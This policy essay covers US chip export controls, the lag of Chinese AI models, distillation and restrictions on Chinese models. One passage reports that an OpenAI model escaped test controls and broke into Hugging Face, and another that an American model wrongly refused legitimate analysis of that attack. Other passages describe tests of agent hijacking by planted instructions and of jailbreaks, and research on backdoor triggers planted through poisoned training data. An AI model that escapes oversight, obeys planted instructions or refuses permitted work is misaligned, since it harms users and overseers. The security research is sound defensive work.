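IFP estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Business Standard reports. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in South-east Asia, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the study, reports that IFP expects rentals to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027, while China's total grows from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. IFP also urged Washington to restrict such rentals. BIS did so in November, so the forecast for 2027 may prove too high.

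Estimates of China's total AI computing power are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source, including rented ones, and estimated the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated 2.8 million from the computing power that China's models seem to need, though by its own account it relies on a good deal of guesswork.

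The largest Chinese companies seem to have relied heavily on renting chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, reports that training has shifted steadily abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on Nvidia's H20. The timing suggests that this restriction moved some computing out of China without preventing it. However, the companies now depend on data-centre owners whom Washington can pressure.

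Chinese developers would also have many other places to rent computing power. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that companies can rent about 9 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice IFP's figure for all of China's computing power. Some Chinese developers probably rent inside the United States, where the new rule doesn't reach them, but Carnegie cautions that much less is known about this.

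### How far behind Chinese models are

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first test, ExploitBench, gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored their progress towards turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and previously the best open-weight one, scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

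The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes call the results preliminary. They ran only some tests on K3 and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would get less help with an attack than the scores imply. The simulated network had no defenders. Hacking is only one skill, so K3's poor results don't show how far it trails at others, such as writing software.

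Other estimates give the gap in months. Epoch AI tracks it for Chinese models and for open-weight models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models that perform about as well.

| Models compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
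| Chinese and American, general ability, 2026 | About 6.5 months | IFP, in ServerNews |
| Open-weight and closed, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Chinese and American, forecast | 3 to 6 months | AI Futures Project |

The UK institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks has narrowed.

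Stanford's AI Index, which Rogelberg (2026) covers in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, gives a very different impression. It relies partly on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7%, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. The percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A 39-point lead means that people would choose the American answer about 56% of the time. But both models can answer many of the questions people ask well, so they could nearly tie on Arena even if one were much better at hard tasks.

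scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also distinguishes two meanings of a lag in months. It can be the time since an American model was first as good as today's best Chinese model, or the time China will take to match today's best American model, which nobody knows until it happens. The two differ when American models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

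Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first chip controls, and the other estimates are later, so none of them provides a baseline from before the controls.

### Copying from American models

IFP calculates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, and that this should put American models about 13 months ahead. The observed lead is half that. Heffernan reports that IFP attributes the shortfall to Chinese developers distilling American models.

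Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say that Chinese companies have done this to them. Anthropic has made the most detailed allegation, which Toner (2026) summarised for the Senate Judiciary Committee. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Toner describes such distillation as a breach of the US developers' terms of service, which is a contractual matter.

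Beijing rejects the accusations, and the Chinese embassy called those against Moonshot entirely unfounded. But Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) identifies Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distill models, including without permission, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial. The papers don't establish how much any particular model gained from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak exploit scores. This explanation is a guess, but it would make sense if safeguards on American models blocked most hacking requests and so left little to copy.

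Anthropic, which competes with these companies, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese models come close only because of talent, loopholes and distillation. It may be right, but no result could count against the controls if a wide gap is taken as proof of success and a narrow one as proof of cheating. Testing the claim would require measuring how much distillation contributes without inferring it from the size of the gap. The missing six months could just as well come from better algorithms, or from rented chips that IFP did not count.

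### Money, stockpiles and efficiency

Chinese developers would be short of computing power even without export controls, because they have less money than their American competitors. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected five large American technology companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and China's four main ones to spend about $102 billion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

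The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If they also paid 60% more for the same computing power, they got less than a sixth as much. At equal prices they would still have got only a quarter as much, so on these numbers most of the shortage comes from lower spending and the rest from the controls. The split is only rough, though, because a company has less reason to raise money for chips it isn't allowed to buy.

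Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. DeepSeek bought many Nvidia chips before the bans, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, and could keep training its models in China while its competitors moved theirs abroad. A model released in 2026 may therefore depend heavily on what the rules allowed in 2022.

China's subsidies work against the export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the American controls. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes newer support, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network to pool computing power. It finds that some of the money is wasted, for instance when chips are allocated to the wrong companies, and that limited computing power is hard to overcome even with massive state support.

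Export controls are part of the reason Chinese developers have made AI more efficient. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, notes that export restrictions and tighter financing led them to concentrate on getting more out of each calculation. Chan told a House committee that Beijing's own priorities also favoured efficient, widely used AI. The methods developers invent because chips are scarce partly make up for the shortage, and they will still work if chips become plentiful.

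### Fewer uses of the models

A country can train one good model with a small share of its chips and still have too few to serve it to everyone who wants it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) therefore argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run.

There are signs that export controls are slowing China. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing its K3 model because it was nearing its server limit, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several Chinese developers, concludes that a shortage of chips and other computing resources is holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that DeepSeek's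 use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

These are anecdotes, and American developers run short of servers too. But the anecdotes fit RAND's argument and concern something leaderboards can't measure.

Export controls can limit how many people Alibaba serves by restricting its supply of chips. But companies outside China can run Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on their own servers, so the controls can't limit how many people use them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

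### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, because the sales Nvidia loses fund Huawei's next chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says only that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production.

Demand has shifted toward Huawei. Its revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, and attributed this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened controls on the H20.

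But sales by a Chinese company don't mean that China can make the chips without foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Part of the revenue growth therefore came from a stock of foreign parts that Huawei can't legally replenish.

Chinese AI chips have also fallen further behind foreign ones. In August 2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, which TSMC manufactured. By the companies' own specifications, it could perform 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That was about twice as many as the V100, then Nvidia's best data-centre chip. The next year Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. In 2026 Huawei's strongest chip has about half the computing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. If controls had sped up Chinese chip design and manufacturing enough to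 make up for what they withheld, the gap would have narrowed.

Evidence on chipmaking tools is more mixed. Revenue at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, grew by about 60% in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls. According to its annual reports, revenue then grew by about 50% in both 2022 and 2023 and by 35% in 2024, so growth does not appear to have accelerated. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that sustaining 50% growth from a larger base is impressive, and that 2021 is a poor baseline because the United States had already restricted Huawei and SMIC. China still has no EUV machine in production, and Epoch doesn't expect one before 2030.

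IFP gives two further reasons for doubt. Controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Huawei can make, however many orders it has, and Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips by restricting foreign ones. The controls have moved customers to Huawei, but Beijing was willing to do this itself, and it restricted H20 imports when Washington allowed sales again in July 2025.

### What the controls cost suppliers

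*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examined what happened to American suppliers when the US government put their Chinese customers under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell relative to the market, reducing their combined value by $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. They cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no evidence that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

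The study covers export controls on Chinese companies in general, so one can't attribute all of the $130 billion to controls on AI chips. It also doesn't measure losses at Dutch, Japanese or South Korean companies, which may gain customers when American competitors withdraw and lose them when their own governments adopt similar controls.

By Epoch AI's count, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 AI chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Its total sales kept rising, so the controls have not left it short of money for research. A smaller supplier that depended more on China would have had a harder time.

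### How many months the controls may be worth

It is well established that the controls limit China's production of chips, and fairly clear that smuggling and rental make up for part of the shortage. How much weaker Chinese models are as a result is mostly conjecture, but IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. IFP equates a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, with a 13-month lead, which is a little over three months per doubling. If the AI Futures Project is right about prices, Chinese companies could buy 1.6 times as much computing power for the same money without the controls. That is about two-thirds of a doubling, so the controls would delay Chinese models by roughly two months, or one month if distillation recovers half. If China would instead have had twice as much computing power without the controls, the delay is about three months, or half that after distillation.

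Nobody designed these estimates to fit together, and either could be badly wrong. The effect may also grow as Huawei runs out of foreign memory and BIS enforces the rule on rentals. Even so, it would take a great deal to reach Anthropic's favourable scenario, in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. By IFP's figures, stopping distillation completely would be enough for a 12-month lead, but a 24-month lead would also require an advantage in computing power of about 170 to 1, ten times the current US advantage.

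## Restrictions on AI systems that come from authoritarian states

Export controls on chips may keep Chinese models a few months behind the best American ones, but most companies don't need the best. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, an Alibaba model, and Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Chip controls don't prevent such uses, so a government that objects to the uses needs to restrict the models coming into the country.

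Officials have given four reasons for keeping out Chinese AI systems: that users' data will reach the Chinese government, which can demand it, that the models are insecure or have hidden behaviour, that their answers are censored or slanted, and that users will come to depend on a supplier that may stop serving them. How well each reason applies depends on whether people use a model through its developer's app or run its weights on their own servers.

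### User data within reach of a foreign state

To establish this ground, a government has to show that the company receives users' data, that it stores the data where the foreign state has jurisdiction, and that the company can't go to court to stop the state from taking it. The government doesn't have to show that anyone has read the data.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek's own app could expose users' data to the Chinese government. According to its privacy policy, the company stores data in China, where the law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on China, stated that Americans' data passed through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government designates as a Chinese military company. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to an affiliate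 of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without users' consent. None of this proves that a Chinese agency has read anyone's prompts.

CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the American government's privacy complaints about DeepSeek could apply equally to American chatbots, which also collect prompts and personal details. DeepSeek differs because the Chinese government can compel it to hand over that data.

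### Insecure and hidden behaviour

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published the most detailed evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

One test examined whether attackers could hijack AI agents. An agent that reads emails or web pages for its user may obey instructions that an attacker has planted there instead of obeying the user. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The harmful actions included phishing, running malware and stealing login details, iHLS reports.

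CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, adds that one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and romance fraud.

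These results deserve some caution. A buyer can't work out from "twelve times as likely" how often an agent will be fooled. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the models it tested are more than a year old. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was more favourable. It found that the model still helped with developing cyberattacks but appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. Security therefore seems to depend at least partly on how developers train their models, and they can improve it.

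Hidden behaviour is harder to establish. The best evidence would be a trigger, an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found something close to this in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time, but the rate rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have had this side effect without its developers noticing.

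Deliberately planting a hidden trigger in a model takes little effort. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough. That experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is far less harmful than sabotaging a power station. But a compromised model can pass standard safety tests and misbehave only on very specific inputs, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article also cites 352,000 suspicious files that researchers found on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Infected files are easier to deal with than hidden triggers, because a company can insist on file formats that can't run code. DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, told Congress that it does this and treats everything the models produce as untrusted (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

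### Censored and slanted answers

To show that a model is slanted, researchers have to ask several models the same questions in more than one language and compare the answers with an independent account of the facts. CAISI asked DeepSeek's and American models 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, and did so in English as well as Chinese.

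For a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. A fluent answer that leaves out the Tiananmen killings is more likely to mislead users than a refusal, which they can see.

A model's political slant can also vary with the language it is used in. CAISI (2025) measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with. It found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Spanish ministry would therefore have different reasons to worry about the model than a Chinese-speaking community in Madrid would.

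Some censorship comes from filters that a company adds to its app, and some is in the model's weights. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity showed that retraining can remove much of the censorship in the weights. It collected questions on about 300 topics that Beijing censors, trained DeepSeek's R1 to answer them, and published the retrained model.

### Dependence on a supplier

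Showing that a company depends on an AI model from an authoritarian state would require evidence of how long the model would take to replace, how much that would cost, and whether the supplier or its government has the power and a motive to withdraw it. The model's popularity alone is weak evidence, because companies that can switch models in an afternoon don't depend on any particular one.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks. The committees argue that a model is worse than the equipment because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining low-cost exports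 with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which is fair evidence of what some people in China hope for. CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models would give the party leverage even if Beijing did nothing.

The analogy with Huawei is weak in one respect. Telecoms operators had to send workers up masts to replace its radios, whereas a company that uses a standard chat model can often send its requests to another model. Replacing a model that the company has spent months adapting takes far more work. Some new Chinese licences do require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which gives the committees one good piece of evidence that terms are tightening.

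### The same model in an app and on a server in Frankfurt

Suppose a tax adviser in Frankfurt wants help with letters from clients. She could paste them into a Chinese company's app, which runs on servers in China, or have an IT firm install the same company's open-weight model on a server in Frankfurt.

If the adviser uses the app, her clients' incomes and addresses go to China, so the data-based reason for restriction applies in full, whereas with the Frankfurt server they stay in Germany. A file of weights can't send data by itself, although an agent running on it could if the IT firm gave it internet access. The adviser should still ask who owns the server, because US authorities may be able to demand the data if the owner is an American cloud company.

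The IT firm still faces the risks of hijacking and hidden triggers, but it can test a fixed copy of the model, keep it away from passwords and payment systems, and check its output. The app's operator, by contrast, can change the model at any time without telling anyone.

A Chinese model running on a server in Frankfurt doesn't include the censorship filters of the developer's app, but it keeps any slant in its weights. This hardly matters for letters about tax deductions, but it would matter a great deal if a school used the same server to teach Chinese history.

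The supplier can close the adviser's app account at any time, but it can't delete the copy of the AI system on the Frankfurt server, so she depends on the supplier only for newer versions. Using that server largely removes two grounds for restricting the system, data and dependence, but leaves most of the security and censorship problems.

### What partners restricted, and by what law

Most partners acted within months of R1's release in January 2025, and most of their measures fit the app better than the weights.

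| State | Measure | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025: the privacy regulator orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | EU data protection law |
| Germany | June 2025: Berlin's data protection commissioner reports the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act |
| Taiwan | January 2025: the digital ministry bars use by public bodies and critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity rules for public bodies |
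| Australia | February 2025: the Home Affairs department orders DeepSeek's products off government systems | The government's protective security framework |
| South Korea | February 2025: ministries block DeepSeek on their computers, and the company suspends new downloads for two months | Ministries' own security rules; privacy law for the downloads |
| Czech Republic | July 2025: the government bans DeepSeek's products in state administration | A formal warning under cybersecurity law |

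The Italian and German regulators had to find a breach of a law that binds every company. The Italian regulator rejected DeepSeek's claims that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Berlin commissioner complained that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's. The same test applies to other countries, and in 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending data to the United States for much the same reason.

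Governments need much less justification to restrict AI systems on their own computers than to restrict them for the public. Citizens don't lose access when a ministry chooses its own software, and a ministry may reasonably refuse a risk that it can't measure. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the South Korean foreign, trade and defence ministries limited use of DeepSeek because of concerns about data collection and possible leaks. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) lists Belgium, Canada, India and the Netherlands among the other countries that have limited officials' use.

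The Czech cybersecurity agency defined the scope of its warning most carefully, exempting DeepSeek's open models if the user runs them locally, with no contact with the company's servers. The United States later took the opposite approach.

### The Homeland Security order and products built on DeepSeek

Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, signed an order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026. The department made it public in October, in the Federal Register. The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky information technology from its own purchases and systems after an inter-agency council recommends exclusion.

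A US order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products. The removal requirement is broader than the purchasing ban because it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the order's text as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Parallel orders for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies define the banned products more narrowly and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

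An American company might download DeepSeek's weights, adapt them, and sell a federal agency a document search tool that runs entirely in Virginia. On a plain reading, the agency must remove the tool, although no data go to China. It's much less clear whether the agency must also remove a product whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. The phrase "developed using" could cover that too, and a cautious supplier would assume that it does.

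Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clauses must make reasonable inquiries, including about their subcontractors, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of identifying it. Agencies could request an exception within 60 days of the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Those 60 days ended in September, before the notice appeared. The secretary must review the order every year.

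Most of the reasons in the order concern DeepSeek's own service: its Chinese servers, its collection of personal details and the prompts that officials might type into it. For a copy running in Virginia, the department's remaining concern is that the model itself might contain malware or other flaws. The research it cites on this point is about DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The department also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. CAISI's hijacking results would have supported the order's broad wording better.

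The DeepSeek order is also oddly narrow because it names only one developer. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, a use the order does not prohibit.

The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* reports that Beijing called the order discriminatory. China is in a poor position to complain. It has approved no American model for public use, and its authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*.

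### Proposals against Kimi, Qwen and other models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which narrowed the gap with American models, led officials in Washington to consider broader restrictions: sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that the administration backed off after protests from industry. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that 179 companies signed a letter against restrictions, with OpenAI, Google and Amazon joining later.

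Both sides had money at stake. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models. But OpenAI also signed the letter, which suggests that its position was more complicated.

Since then officials have looked for gentler methods. In November they were considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose which Chinese models they use. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, had predicted this kind of policy, in which the government creates enough regulatory risk that cautious companies give up Chinese models on their own. Such a policy would be hard to challenge in court because it might never formally forbid anything.

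The House committees' report of 20 November goes further, recommending that Chinese models be banned from all federal systems and contract work and removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees cite attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Those attacks are a reason to strengthen banks' defences, but a South Korean or US ban on Chinese models wouldn't have stopped the attacker, who could have downloaded the model anyway.

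Much of the anger at Moonshot concerns distillation, which is unrelated to user safety. If Moonshot copied an American model, that might justify penalties, but the copy would be no more dangerous to Airbnb's customers than the original. Just Security argues that such complaints should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods.

### Free speech, origin and cost

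A ban on private use, unlike a ban on government use, may infringe people's right to receive information. The European Convention on Human Rights protects this right "regardless of frontiers". In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. If Americans have a right to read Chinese government pamphlets, it is hard to see why they wouldn't also have a right to read the answers of Chinese chatbots.

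Defenders of restrictions can cite the US Supreme Court's January 2025 decision to uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. But the court based its decision on the data TikTok collected from 170 million Americans, not on the fear that Beijing would manipulate what they saw. That reasoning could cover DeepSeek's app, but not a downloaded model that sends no data to China. European courts went further in one case, upholding the EU's 2022 ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT, but that was a wartime measure against an outlet the Kremlin controlled. An ordinary chatbot's slant in peacetime justifies a label or a warning much more easily than a ban.

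Just Security mainly objects that governments should judge a model by its behavior rather than its origin. It would require every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of control before it could be sold. Remler accepts much of this. He argues that backdoors, hijacking and ideological slant can be measured, and he expects no current Chinese model to meet a proper standard. If he is right, neutral tests would keep out current Chinese models but let in a better one later.

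A stronger reply is that tests can miss a hidden trigger, so a buyer has to consider who could have ordered one. Uren counters that any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. He has a point, and companies should take DoorDash's precautions with American models too. But a Chinese developer is less able than an American one to refuse a secret order. This is a sensible reason to avoid its models in a power grid's control room, where one failure could be disastrous, but not to ban them from a restaurant's booking system.

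Restrictions also cost users money. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) as Chinese ones, according to Uren. The per-token price exaggerates the difference, because a better model may need fewer tokens or attempts. CAISI found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. Still, in August 2026 American customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, sent 60% of their tokens to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Presumably many of these customers found them cheaper for their work.

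Restrictions on Chinese models would also deprive some users of a tool for work that American models may refuse to do. In 2026, according to Just Security, an OpenAI model escaped the controls on a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked a closed model from an American developer to analyse the attack, but the model wrongly classified the request as hacking and refused it. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it ran on its own servers.

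### Chinese models as insurance, and Beijing's draft controls

Downloaded models also appeal to companies and ministries outside the United States because no government can recall a file that is already on their servers. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreigners' access to the best American models. Even an ally that distrusts Beijing may want downloaded Chinese models as insurance if it thinks Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut it off at the same time. An article in Lawfare warns against treating chip controls as a template for controls on models, noting how far Chinese open models have risen while the chip restrictions were in force.

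The insurance is far from complete. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. A user needs at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold the model, and the United States controls the supply of those chips. A copy from 2026 would also soon be inadequate for defending networks against newer models, though it would keep a ministry's translation service running for years.

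On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The public comment period closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

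Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that meets any of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3;
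- it ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance, use or safety.

The last test could cover almost any successful model, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that models with strong hacking abilities would face an outright export ban. A future GLM model good enough to help a company in Hugging Face's position might therefore be unavailable outside China.

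The planned curbs exempt weights that are already public, so existing copies would be unaffected. For new open models, the ministries promise streamlined procedures, including automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville asks whether this will only add paperwork or will give Beijing real control over open releases. Even if officials approve everything at first, they would have a legal way to block later releases, which the dependence argument requires and previously lacked.

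China's commerce ministry says the proposed controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), they would not restrict apps or remote access through a developer's own servers. This is backwards for foreign users, because Beijing would regulate the weights, which users can keep, but not the services, which collect their data and can be switched off.

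New American limits on renting chips abroad could also delay the next generation of Chinese models. Zhipu had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but the limits could push it into 2027, according to a source cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

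An ally that wants protection from an American cut-off could use open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta or the French company Mistral instead of Chinese ones, since Washington can't recall those weights either. The House committees concede that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance, and they recommend building one. If the United States succeeded, allies could get the same protection with fewer security and censorship problems.

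## The dispute over chipmaking tools sold by allies

A government can ban a Chinese model from its offices on its own, but keeping chipmaking machines out of China takes several governments. American, Dutch and Japanese companies all make the machines, so a factory that can't buy from one may be able to buy from another. This substitution, known as leakage, gives each supplier country a stake in what the others export. American legislators cite it to justify seeking a say over a Dutch company's sales.

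### Two suppliers and one buyer

The numbers in this example are invented. Countries A and B each make a chipmaking machine, and a hostile country needs one of the two to make its AI chips. Each country loses $3 billion in sales if it stops exporting. If both stop, the delay to the hostile country's AI is worth $5 billion to each of them. If only one stops, the delay is worth $1 billion to each, and the country that keeps exporting gains $2 billion in extra sales.

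| Net gain, $ billion | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A +2, B +2 | A −2, B +3 |
| **A sells** | A +3, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by selling, whatever B does. If B restricts, A gains $3 billion by selling instead of $2 billion by restricting. If B sells, A breaks even by selling instead of losing $2 billion by restricting. The same is true for B, so both sell and gain nothing, although each would have gained $2 billion if both had restricted. This can happen even when both governments take the danger seriously.

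An agreement would solve this, provided each country could check the other's exports. A powerful partner could also solve it by threatening to fine either country more than $2 billion for selling. Both would then restrict sales, and both would be better off than without the threat.

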